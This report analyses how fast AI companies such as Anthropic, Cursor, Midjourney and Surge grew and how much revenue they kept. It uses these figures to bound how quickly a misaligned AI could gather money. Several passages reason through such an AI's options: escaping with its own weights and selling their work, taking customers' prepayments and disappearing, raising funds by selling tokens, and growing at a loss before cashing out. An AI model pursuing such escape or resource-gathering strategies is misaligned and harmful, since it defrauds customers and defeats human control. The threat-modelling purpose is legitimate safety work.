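In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon become better programmers than people and then speed up AI research. Its leading AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, has revenue of $140 billion in 2027. Randaly (2025) called this implausible in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Randaly pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect its revenue to pass $125 billion until 2029, and that *AI 2027* seemed to assume a near-monopoly on AI agents. In the comments, Randaly added that large sales to businesses often take longer to close than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals.

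Several of these arguments have failed. OpenAI's forecast was a poor guide, since by December 2026 the company was planning for $105 billion in 2027. Large revenues didn't require a monopoly, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reached run rates of $50 billion or more while competing with each other. Slow sales to businesses didn't hold Anthropic back, as the number of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 12,000 in a year. Many of these customers may have started small rather than making one large purchase, which would explain how they avoided the delays Randaly described.

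The clearest failed prediction was about investors. When OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion, Randaly wrote that it would not be able to raise that much "ever again". OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to dpa-AFX.

It is too early to judge the forecast of $140 billion. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied to Randaly that OpenBrain stood for whichever company was in the lead, so the forecast now applies to Anthropic. If Anthropic kept its sales at their third-quarter level through 2027, it would take in $68 billion, about half the forecast. If it reaches a run rate of $110 billion by the end of 2026, its 2027 revenue would have to average only 27% above that rate to match the forecast. OpenAI would fall short even if it met its own target. It is also too early to judge Randaly's claim that OpenAI would probably be unable to make a profit even without spending on research,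 since the company was still making heavy losses in late 2026.

Epoch AI was more cautious. It doubted that OpenAI would reach its target of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 because "Companies usually don't do this", and it called even $50 billion an impressive feat. OpenAI reached a run rate of $50 billion two years before 2028.

OpenAI no longer looks unlikely to reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028, though this remains uncertain. Its revenue would have to grow 2.9-fold in two years, from $35 billion in 2026. Nvidia's revenue grew by more than that in two years from a base of $28 billion, so there is a precedent for the growth OpenAI still needs, though not for its whole path to $100 billion. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn.

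Epoch AI also extrapolated each company's past growth, which gave 3.4-fold growth a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most. OpenAI actually grew about 2.7-fold, which was between its budget and the trend. Anthropic grew about 11-fold, slightly above the trend and nearly three times what it had expected. The extrapolation was therefore much more accurate for Anthropic than the company's own forecast, although Epoch AI had warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

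Randaly and Epoch AI were both writing mainly about OpenAI, but Anthropic grew fastest. A forecast about one company can easily turn out right while another company breaks the record, because the fastest of several companies will usually outgrow any one chosen in advance. An upper bound has to hold for the fastest company, so it needs to be set well above a forecast for a single company.

Epoch AI's survey, if treated as a ceiling in October 2025, implied that a company with $10 billion in revenue would need at least about ten months to double it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then doubled about every three months for three quarters, starting from an annualised $8 billion at the end of 2025.

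## How much of its revenue does a fast-growing company keep?

Companies that grow at record speed usually keep little or none of what their customers pay them. Anthropic earned $21.3 billion in revenue between 2023 and June 2026, and its costs were about $12.3 billion more than that. Record revenues therefore overstate what a misaligned AI could gather by growing as these companies did. How much they overstate it depends on the AI's costs, which could be far lower than an ordinary company's.

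### From run rate to money in the bank

Suppose a company's annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 million to $100 million in 12 months, roughly as Cursor's did. Its revenue over that year totals only about $21.5 million, or (100 − 1)/ln 100, and about half of that arrives in the last 1.8 months.

The company then has to pay its costs. In 2025 the venture capital firm Bessemer put the average gross margin at about 25% for its fastest-growing AI companies and about 60% for a slower-growing group. Suppose also that the company has 30 employees on average, each costing $250,000 a year.

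| | 25% gross margin | 60% gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue earned in the year | $21.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Direct costs, such as computing | $16.1 million | $8.6 million |
| Left after direct costs | $5.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Staff costs | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Left after staff costs | A loss of $2.1 million | $5.4 million |

At the higher margin, the company keeps about $5 for every $100 of run rate it announces, before paying for marketing, offices and tax. At the lower margin, it loses money. An AI that did all the work itself would pay for computing instead of wages.

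Even the profitable version needs money to start. If it spends its staff budget evenly over the year, its sales don't cover its costs until the run rate reaches $12.5 million, in the seventh month. By then it is $2.6 million short. Investors normally cover a shortfall like this. An AI with almost no money would have to find another source of funding, cut its costs or grow more slowly.

This assumes that customers pay monthly. If they all paid for a year in advance, the company would collect about $100 million in the same 12 months, because each new contract would bring in its full annual value upfront. Nearly 80% of that money would be for services the company had not yet provided. An honest company would have to spend much of it providing those services, but a misaligned AI might take the money and disappear. Revenue is therefore a poor upper bound on the cash an AI could collect from customers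 who prepay, and ARR is a safer one. But I expect few customers would pay a year ahead to a supplier they had never heard of.

Refunds reduce what a company can safely count as its own. Card networks typically give customers around 120 days to dispute a charge. In this example, nearly 80% of the year's revenue arrives in the last 120 days, so at the end of the year customers could still reclaim most of what they had paid. The faster a company grows, the larger the share of its revenue that falls within this period.

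### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion, about half that. The share is higher than the fifth in the example because Anthropic's run rate grew much less than a hundredfold.

Its costs were even higher. The table uses the operating results from *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (Financial Express and The Tribune), and the last column shows total operating costs divided by revenue.

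| Period | Operating profit or loss | Costs per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Loss of $0.55 billion | $14.44 |
| 2024 | Loss of $2.98 billion | $8.72 |
| 2025 | Loss of $8.06 billion | $2.76 |
| Q1 2026 | Loss of $1.67 billion | $1.35 |
| Q2 2026 | Profit of $0.97 billion | $0.92 |
| Q3 2026 | Loss of $0.57 billion | $1.03 |

The 2025 loss includes $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. OpenAI's costs that year were similar relative to revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts that show $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue, or $2.60 of costs per dollar of revenue.

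Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The Indian Express reports that it fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, but its revenue grew much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, sales rose without a matching rise in costs.

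Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware calculates that these took at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers and up to $0.6 billion for free access to Claude. On these figures, Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports a margin of minus 94% for 2024, which means that Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid.

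The 85% figure probably overstates how much Anthropic keeps, because it doesn't subtract the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that sell Claude, which count as marketing costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after those fees and other marketing costs. The split between serving and research costs is also partly a matter of judgement, because both use the same computers and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

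Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Based on Sacra's figures, its quarterly computing bill rose by about $4.3 billion while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to computing. But the third quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

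Operating profit therefore isn't a very good guide to how much money a company has gained. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, about 20% of its revenue, despite an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Part of the difference is that the donation charge and staff pay in shares count as costs but use no cash. Another part is timing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that the company attributed some of its first-half cash flow to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers.

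Some of that cash didn't come from customers either. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest in the first half of the year. Most of the money earning that interest came from investors. The newsletter thezvi quotes a SemiAnalysis calculation that by June 2026 Anthropic had used up $9.4 billion of the capital it had raised. On that measure, Anthropic had not yet accumulated any money from its customers.

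### Why Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than 100 times its operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

For example, suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for a fixed number of shares. If the company's value rises until those shares are worth $5 billion, what it owes the investor is worth $4 billion more. Its accounts record that increase as a loss, although no money has left the company.

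The charge therefore grew as investors valued Anthropic more highly, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The net loss is a very poor measure of how much of its revenue Anthropic kept, and it is not evidence that fast growth uses up enormous sums.

### Companies that sell other people's models and labour

Cursor runs its own models, but it also pays Anthropic and other developers when its customers use their models. Part of what those customers pay is therefore counted twice in the revenue records, as Cursor's revenue and again as Anthropic's.

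Cursor's pricing shows how little a company can keep after paying for the models it uses. In June 2025 it changed its $20 monthly plan to include at least $20 of model use at the model developers' public prices. If a customer used the whole allowance, Cursor would have kept nothing unless it had negotiated a discount. Its margin therefore had to come from discounts, customers who used less than their allowance, and extra charges for heavy users. Some customers were charged more than they expected, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

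A company that pays for another developer's models can raise its margin by building or adapting its own. Sacra notes that Cursor based Composer 2.5 on an openly released model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which gives Cursor more control over its costs. An AI that ran its own model would also avoid paying a developer, but would still need to pay for computers.

Bessemer's fastest growers had lower margins than its slower ones, which suggests that some of them grew quickly by charging too little. Demand naturally grows quickly when a company sells a dollar of computing for 80 cents. The growth still counts as a record, but the company loses money on every sale and needs outside money to keep growing.

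Mercor, which recruits specialists to help AI developers train their models, counts everything its customers pay as revenue. Much of this gross revenue goes to the contractors who do the work, and what remains is net revenue.

Suppose the contractors receive 70 cents of every dollar. A company with $100 million of gross revenue then has $30 million of net revenue, from which it still has to pay its own staff. If the contractors' share stays constant, gross and net revenue double at the same rate. But net revenue doesn't reach $100 million until gross revenue is $333 million, about 1.7 doublings after gross revenue reached $100 million. At two months per doubling, the company takes about three and a half months longer to reach $100 million if net revenue is counted instead of gross.

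Anthropic and OpenAI differ in the same way over sales through cloud companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's share of such sales at about 20 cents per dollar. Net revenue is the better measure for estimating what an AI could accumulate, because it leaves out money the company doesn't keep.

### Customers who leave and bills still to come

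A run rate doesn't account for customers who will leave, and their loss is easy to miss while a company is growing fast. The company in the first example grows by 47% a month, so new sales would hide a monthly loss of 5% of its revenue. If the new sales stopped, losses at that rate would halve its revenue in a little over a year.

Anthropic has kept its revenue so far. The Indian Express reports that for every $100 customers were spending a year earlier, the same group was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who had left. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for what they use, and most of them can cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months.

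Anthropic will also have to turn some paying customers away. It estimates that roughly $2 billion of its revenue over those nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their access.

The costs are harder to reduce. Sacra reports that by November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About $70 billion of this was due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. For example, either side can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice from early 2027. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not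 it uses the computers.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup these commitments. Anthropic should be able to pay easily if growth resumes, but if demand is nearing saturation, much of the money it now holds could go to suppliers. Anthropic is therefore free to direct less money than it has in the bank.

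Suppliers would be unlikely to sign long contracts with an AI acting alone, so it would probably have fewer commitments and be freer to spend what it earned. But it would have to buy computing at short notice, which is what pushed up Anthropic's costs in the third quarter.

### Could an AI keep much more?

The companies with record growth may well be a misleading guide to how much revenue an AI would keep, because much of their spending is a choice. If Anthropic had spent nothing on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, its operating loss of $0.7 billion would have become a profit of more than $5 billion, about a third of its revenue. It couldn't have done this for long, because customers would have moved to better models from its rivals. But an AI that escaped with a copy of its own weights would have a model that someone else had already paid to develop,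 and it could sell that model's work for months before the model became outdated.

Spending on growth is optional too. Suppose the company in the first example stops trying to grow once its run rate reaches $100 million, wins no new customers, and loses 5% of its revenue each month. It would bring in about $77 million over the following year, more than three times what it brought in while growing. At a 60% gross margin, $46 million would be left after direct costs. An AI that wanted cash could grow at a loss and then stop, so a forecast based only on the growth phase would seriously underestimate how much cash it could gather.

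Some businesses keep most of what they earn even while they grow. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs very little, so a developer with no employees may have few costs beyond hosting and payment fees. Some crypto exchanges with few staff also keep most of the fees they collect. A trading firm has no customers to serve, and it normally counts its gains after subtracting what it paid for the assets it sold. But a trader's profits depend on how much capital it has, which is a serious limit for an AI that starts with almost none.

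A cautious upper bound should therefore assume that an AI keeps most of its revenue. Anthropic's 85% gross margin is a reasonable figure, since it excludes research costs and an AI might need neither employees nor sales partners. At that margin, an AI that grew at Cursor's pace, from a run rate of $1 million to $100 million in a year, would have about $18 million at the end of the year if its customers paid monthly.

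This combines the growth of one company with the margin of another, and most companies probably couldn't achieve both. To keep 85% of its revenue, an AI would have to charge well above its costs, and competitors selling at a loss would undercut it. But high growth and high margins can occur together when demand exceeds supply. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and it made an operating profit after paying for all its research.

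## How much did the record companies depend on investors' money?

Anthropic could not have built its business without investors, but a few companies have passed $100 million in annual revenue with little or no outside money. Those few are the most relevant to an AI acting alone, because it would probably struggle to attract investors.

### Anthropic's wealth came from investors

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, according to its prospectus as quoted by thezvi. It still had 93% of that amount, with $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. All of this was investors' money, since Anthropic had made a loss overall.

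Most of the money arrived late. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put the total raised by late 2025 at $27.3 billion, which suggests that about $114 billion came in over the following six or seven months. Of that, $65 billion came from a single funding round at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $79.4 billion from 956.4 million new shares at $83 each, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Press reports put the total at $107.3 billion, but that includes about $2 billion that went to Anthropic's founders for some of their own shares. Anthropic expected to receive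 $104.8 billion after fees.

That is about 2.7 times the roughly $38 billion that Anthropic had earned from customers between the start of 2023 and September 2026. Anthropic could perhaps have raised more. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available, though investors often ask for more than they expect to get.

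The sale price valued Anthropic's existing shares at about $1.1 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, so investors were paying nearly 14 times that amount, mostly for revenue they expected it to earn later.

A ceiling based on revenue leaves out investors' money. An AI acting alone could hardly sell shares on a stock exchange, which requires audited accounts and named directors. But other ways of raising money have fewer requirements. The crypto exchange Binance, for example, got its starting funds by selling digital tokens to the public.

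### What Anthropic needed the money for

A developer has to spend a great deal on training a frontier model before it can sell anything. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* lists Anthropic funding rounds of $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. The company had therefore raised about $704 million before it launched its first product, Claude, in early 2023.

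By the end of 2023, Google, Amazon and other investors had brought the total raised or promised to about $7.2 billion. Anthropic's run rate was then probably around $100 million. (Techzine gives about $100 million as its revenue for 2023, but the prospectus gives $41 million, so the higher figure is presumably a run rate.)

Anthropic could not have built Claude or set its growth record without this early money, but it needed only a small part of the $141.1 billion. Nearly all the money it raised in 2026 was still in the bank at the end of June, so that money can't have paid for the models customers were buying by then.

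Unspent money may still have helped Anthropic grow, because suppliers were presumably more willing to sign long computing contracts with a company that had so much cash.

Anthropic also benefits from money that investors put into other companies. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. If lenders stopped funding these deals, Anthropic could lose computing capacity regardless of customer demand.

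Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both rent computers to Anthropic. Unlike ordinary investors, they get some of their investment back as sales, which gives them an extra reason to fund a fast-growing customer.

An AI that escaped with its own weights would need far less capital than Anthropic did, so the smaller software companies are a better guide to how much it would need.

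### How much money the fastest startups could have used

Slack, Wiz, Cursor and Lovable all took venture capital. Fast-growing companies can raise much more than they need, because investors compete to fund them.

A rough calculation shows how much outside money each record company could have used while growing from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue. It assumes that revenue grew at a constant percentage rate and that costs were a fixed multiple of revenue. For example, a company that spends $2 for every $1 of revenue needs another $1 of outside money.

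| Company | Time from $1 million to $100 million | Revenue earned on the way | Outside money needed at $2 of costs per $1 of revenue | Outside money needed at $5 of costs per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 36 months | $65 million | $65 million | $260 million |
| Wiz | 18 months | $32 million | $32 million | $130 million |
| Cursor | 12 months | $21 million | $21 million | $86 million |
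| Lovable | 8 months | $14 million | $14 million | $57 million |

If two companies have the same ratio of costs to revenue, the one that grows faster needs less money to reach $100 million, because it makes losses for less time. This calculation leaves out the cost of building the product and finding the first customers.

The companies probably spent their investors' money on different things. Wiz sold large contracts to businesses, which normally takes salespeople whose wages a company has to pay for months before the contracts bring in any money. Slack offered a free basic version, so it had to run the service for many people who paid nothing. For Cursor and Lovable, the main cost of an extra user was the use of AI models.

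Investors' money can arrive late in a company's growth, as it did for Cursor. Sacra reports that Cursor raised $60 million in August 2024 and $105 million that December, and its figure for total funding implies that earlier investors put in roughly $15 million. If Cursor grew steadily through 2024, its annualised revenue was between $15 million and $22 million in August. It would then have completed more than half of the doublings between $1 million and $100 million on about $15 million of outside money.

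The December round came when Cursor had almost reached $100 million, too late to make much difference. To use up the other $75 million by the end of the year, Cursor would have had to spend about $4.50 for every dollar customers paid it. That is possible but seems high for a small company that mostly used other developers' models. Much of the money was probably unspent when Cursor set its record.

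Some of the investors' money may well have sped up Cursor's growth by paying for cheap or free use. Sacra reports that in April 2026 Cursor was still losing money on individual developers' accounts, although its large business accounts covered their direct costs. Most of its customers in 2024 were individual developers, and fewer would have signed up if Cursor had charged them enough to cover its costs. If higher prices had cut its growth from 47% a month to 30%, for example, Cursor would have taken about 17 and a half months to grow from $1 million to $100 million, almost as long as Wiz took.

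Investors probably mattered more to Cursor's later growth. It raised $900 million in June 2025 and $2.3 billion that November. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue then grew from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. In April 2026, revenue was only slightly higher than the direct cost of serving customers, so investors must have been paying for most of the wages and the development of its own models. This may partly explain why Cursor's growth slowed less than that of the other record companies as it got bigger.

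### Companies that grew without investors

Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions, has never taken outside investment. The company profile *Midjourney* dates the company's public launch to July 2022. According to AI Magazine (2026), it was making a profit by that August.

The Information's *‘He Doesn’t Need VC in His Life’* reported in late 2023 that Midjourney had generated over $200 million in revenue with 40 employees. It had therefore reached $200 million within a year and a half of its launch. Cursor took 20 months from launch to reach $100 million. Wiz, which held the record at the time, took 18 months to grow from $1 million to $100 million. If the Midjourney figure is right, Midjourney was probably growing faster than Wiz, even though Wiz had venture capital and Midjourney had no investors.

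The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* attributes the figure to one source close to the company, so it warrants some caution. But even half as much revenue would have matched Wiz's record, so the figure would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

Midjourney paid for its growth with subscriptions of $10 to $120 a month. It offered its service through the chat platform Discord, with which it shared revenue, so it didn't have to build its own app first. It spent much of its income on more computing power. Midjourney also develops its own models, so a company can sometimes train a successful model without investors. However, image models in 2022 were far cheaper to train than frontier language models are now. A third of the consumer AI companies that Moore and Andrusko studied had raised significant sums to train models.

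Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with training data written and checked by people, is an even larger example. VietTimes' *Tỷ phú kín tiếng với triết lý “nuôi dạy AI”* reports that Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 with about $2 million of his own savings. Vinn and Hu (2025) report that Surge made over $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and had been profitable. Surge keeps much less than this because it pays people to do much of the work. But its labour costs rise roughly in line with its sales, so it needs little money in advance.

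Surge's rival Scale AI had revenue of $870 million in 2024. Scale started in 2016, and 20VC's *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen* (2025) says that it had raised over $1.3 billion. Surge, which had no investors, therefore earned more revenue in half the time. A lack of investors didn't stop it from overtaking a well-funded competitor, but this isn't a fair test of what capital does, because Surge started much closer to the boom in demand for training data.

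In July 2025, Surge was seeking up to $1 billion from investors. Sacra's *Surge AI* lists $1 billion of funding for that year, but Contrary Research's *Surge AI* says the company has still raised no outside capital. Sacra may have counted the planned round as completed. Either way, Surge had passed $1 billion in revenue before it looked for investors.

Other companies have grown with very little investment. Dina (2026) reports in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* that OOAK, which sells company records for training AI agents, claims to have passed a $100 million revenue run rate on $3.7 million of investment.

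| Company | Annual revenue reached | Outside money raised by then | Raised per $1 of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $100 million | About $7.2 billion, including promises | $72 |
| Cursor | $100 million | About $180 million | $1.80 |
| Scale AI | $850 million | Over $1.3 billion | $1.50 |
| Gamma (AI presentations) | $50 million | Under $25 million | Under $0.50 |
| OOAK | $100 million | $3.7 million | $0.04 |
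| Midjourney | $200 million | None | None |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | None | None |

### How much slower would the records have been?

Anthropic is the clearest case of dependence on investors, because it would have had nothing to sell without them. The evidence that the startups depended on investors is much weaker. Investors choose companies that are already growing, so a fast-growing company will usually have plenty of capital even if the capital did nothing to speed it up. In Moore and Andrusko's sample, the median startup selling to businesses raised its first large round of venture capital nine months after it started charging customers.

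Without investors, Wiz would probably have grown considerably more slowly, since it would have had to pay its salespeople out of early sales. Cursor and Lovable would probably have grown somewhat more slowly, because they would have had to charge more or give less away. That could have delayed each of them by anywhere from a few weeks to a year, depending on how many customers would have accepted higher prices. Slack is harder to judge, because free use cost it money but it had three years to turn free users into paying ones.

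Competition makes the delay harder to estimate. A company that charges enough to cover its costs can grow quickly if its rivals do the same, but it may lose most of its customers if a rival uses investors' money to charge half as much. Midjourney and Surge avoided this problem because enough customers would pay a profitable price.

In the argument from company records, a lack of investors is one of the handicaps that would slow an AI down. The examples of Midjourney and Surge suggest that this handicap is small for some businesses, so a cautious upper bound shouldn't assume slower growth merely because an AI would have no investors. An AI could also choose a business where customers pay early and costs rise with sales. It would still need some money to start, but perhaps no more than the $2 million that Chen is said to have put into Surge.

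### Investors' money that arrives as revenue

A company can depend on investors' money without having investors of its own. Sacra estimates that about a dozen AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, account for most of Surge's growth. Those two companies spent far more than they earned in 2024, so much of what they paid Surge came from investors. OOAK aims its product at the same kind of customer. Anthropic benefits in the same way when Cursor buys access to Claude with money from Cursor's investors.

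CzechCrunch's *Začínaly bez investorů a prorazily* reports that investors put over $200 billion into AI companies in 2025, about half of all startup funding worldwide. An AI could get some of this money without persuading investors to back it, by selling something useful to the companies they fund, which spend quickly and often care more about speed than price. But its sales would depend on those companies continuing to raise money, and could fall sharply if investors lost confidence.

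## How much of the growth came from sudden demand and new technology?

Most of the companies set their growth records while their whole market was expanding very quickly. A market can expand this quickly after a demand shock or a platform shift. A demand shock is a sudden rise in demand that the seller did not cause, such as the need for vaccines in a pandemic. A platform shift is the arrival of a new underlying technology that makes many new products possible at once, such as a language model that can write working software.

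A misaligned AI would not control sudden demand or new technology, so if a company's record growth depended heavily on good timing, it may overstate how fast the AI could gain resources at an ordinary time.

### Demand shocks

Epoch AI found only one company, Moderna, that clearly grew from $1 billion to $10 billion in annual revenue faster than OpenAI. Its reported revenue rose 23-fold in a year, from about $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021. Revenue stayed near $19 billion in 2022, then fell below $7 billion in 2023 and to just over $3 billion in 2024, as governments bought far fewer COVID-19 vaccine doses.

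The pandemic explains only part of Moderna's growth, because very few companies could meet the same demand. Moderna had spent ten years developing the messenger-RNA technology behind its vaccine, and governments ordered doses before regulators had approved it.

The later fall in sales matters less for an AI that wants money quickly. Moderna made about $20 billion of net profit in 2021 and 2022 combined, then lost about $8 billion over the next two years. An AI could stop when demand faded and keep the $20 billion. A cautious upper bound should therefore include temporary spikes.

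Cheniere Energy, which exports American natural gas, had two bursts of growth. The first came between 2015 and 2018, when it opened export terminals that had taken years and billions of dollars to build. The second came in 2022, when its revenue doubled, mainly because gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. By 2024 revenue had fallen back to its 2021 level. A price spike like this helps companies that already have something to sell, so an AI that started with almost nothing would gain little from one.

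Gilead's growth in 2014 also faded, but it came from a new product. Many people already had hepatitis C and were waiting for a better drug. Gilead's drug cured most people who took it, so they didn't need to buy it again.

### Remote hiring and cloud computing

Deel's 20-month growth from $1 million to $100 million in ARR must have begun around the middle of 2020, a few months after the first lockdowns. Deel handles pay and contracts for staff in countries where their employer has no office, and many companies suddenly needed this service when they began hiring remotely.

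But Deel's revenue kept growing after offices reopened, unlike Moderna's. Companies that had hired people abroad through Deel still had to pay them. The pandemic seems to have sped up a lasting change in how companies hire, so Deel kept its customers when the shock ended.

Wiz benefited from a much slower change, the move to cloud computing. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, about 14 years before Wiz was founded to find security weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. The move to the cloud explains why Wiz could find hundreds of customers willing to sign large contracts, but not why it won them in 18 months, since other security companies had had the same opportunity for years. An AI might therefore find a good opening in a market that has existed for a decade.

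### The models behind AI coding tools

Cursor's ARR grew from about $1 million to $100 million during 2024. That June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much better at writing code than earlier models. Anthropic has called Cursor a trusted partner since that release, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

Bolt, which like Lovable builds apps from written descriptions, depended more clearly on the new model. Eric Simons, chief executive of the company behind Bolt, has said in interviews that an early version didn't work well enough with the models available at the start of 2024. The company revived the project after trying Claude 3.5 Sonnet and launched Bolt in October 2024, a month before Lovable launched.

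It is less clear that Claude 3.5 Sonnet set off Cursor's growth. If Cursor's annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew at a constant rate through 2024, nearly half of the doublings between $1 million and $100 million had already happened when the model came out. Asplund's *Cursor at $200M ARR* (2025) puts ARR at $65 million in November 2024, which fits a constant rate but also fits a slow first half followed by a jump in the summer.

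Anthropic's growth in 2026 may have a similar cause. You and Bye suggest it came from coding agents reaching "a critical threshold" around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself, for example by editing files and running tests.

A small improvement in an agent can greatly increase how much people will pay for it. Suppose a programmer would need an hour to do a task with ten steps. Giving the task to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent gets any step wrong, the programmer has to do the whole task by hand.

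| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | None (8 minutes lost) |
| 90% | 35% | 1 minute |
| 95% | 60% | 16 minutes |
| 98% | 82% | 29 minutes |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% turns an agent that is barely worth using into one that saves a quarter of the programmer's time.

The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth supports this explanation. Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025 and made it available to the general public that May. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed for the rest of 2025, but revenue more than doubled in each of the two quarters after Opus 4.5 was released. Claude Code had already been on sale for months, so the better model plausibly explains the change. But Anthropic kept releasing new models, and revenue grew fastest several months after Opus 4.5,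 so the timing can't show how much of the growth came from that model.

Good evidence also suggests that coding produced most of the revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes the growth to a surge in business demand for Claude's coding abilities. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 70 million such users to bring in $65 billion a year.

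You and Bye compare the surge to the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 had brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualised revenue more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Revenue from coding agents might slow in the same way, unless models reach another threshold, such as completing large projects or automating other office work. They also give another possible reading, in which AI keeps spreading through the whole economy without the slowdown other technologies have had.

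Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, for several possible reasons. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, after which companies began limiting their engineers' spending. Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest customers, encouraged staff to use in-house tools. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts more weight on competition, since users disliked several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If the craze caused much of the surge, some of the record growth was closer to a demand shock than to a platform shift.

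### Comparing rivals in the same market

If several companies in one market grow very fast together, the market probably explains much of the leader's growth. The leader's extra growth compared with the others is a rough measure of its own contribution, though it also includes luck and any head start.

Asplund estimates the ARR of four AI coding companies in March 2025:

| Company | ARR | Doublings from $1 million | Doublings behind Cursor |
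|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $200 million | 7.6 | |
| Bolt | $40 million | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| v0 | $36 million | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Lovable | $17 million | 4.1 | 3.6 |

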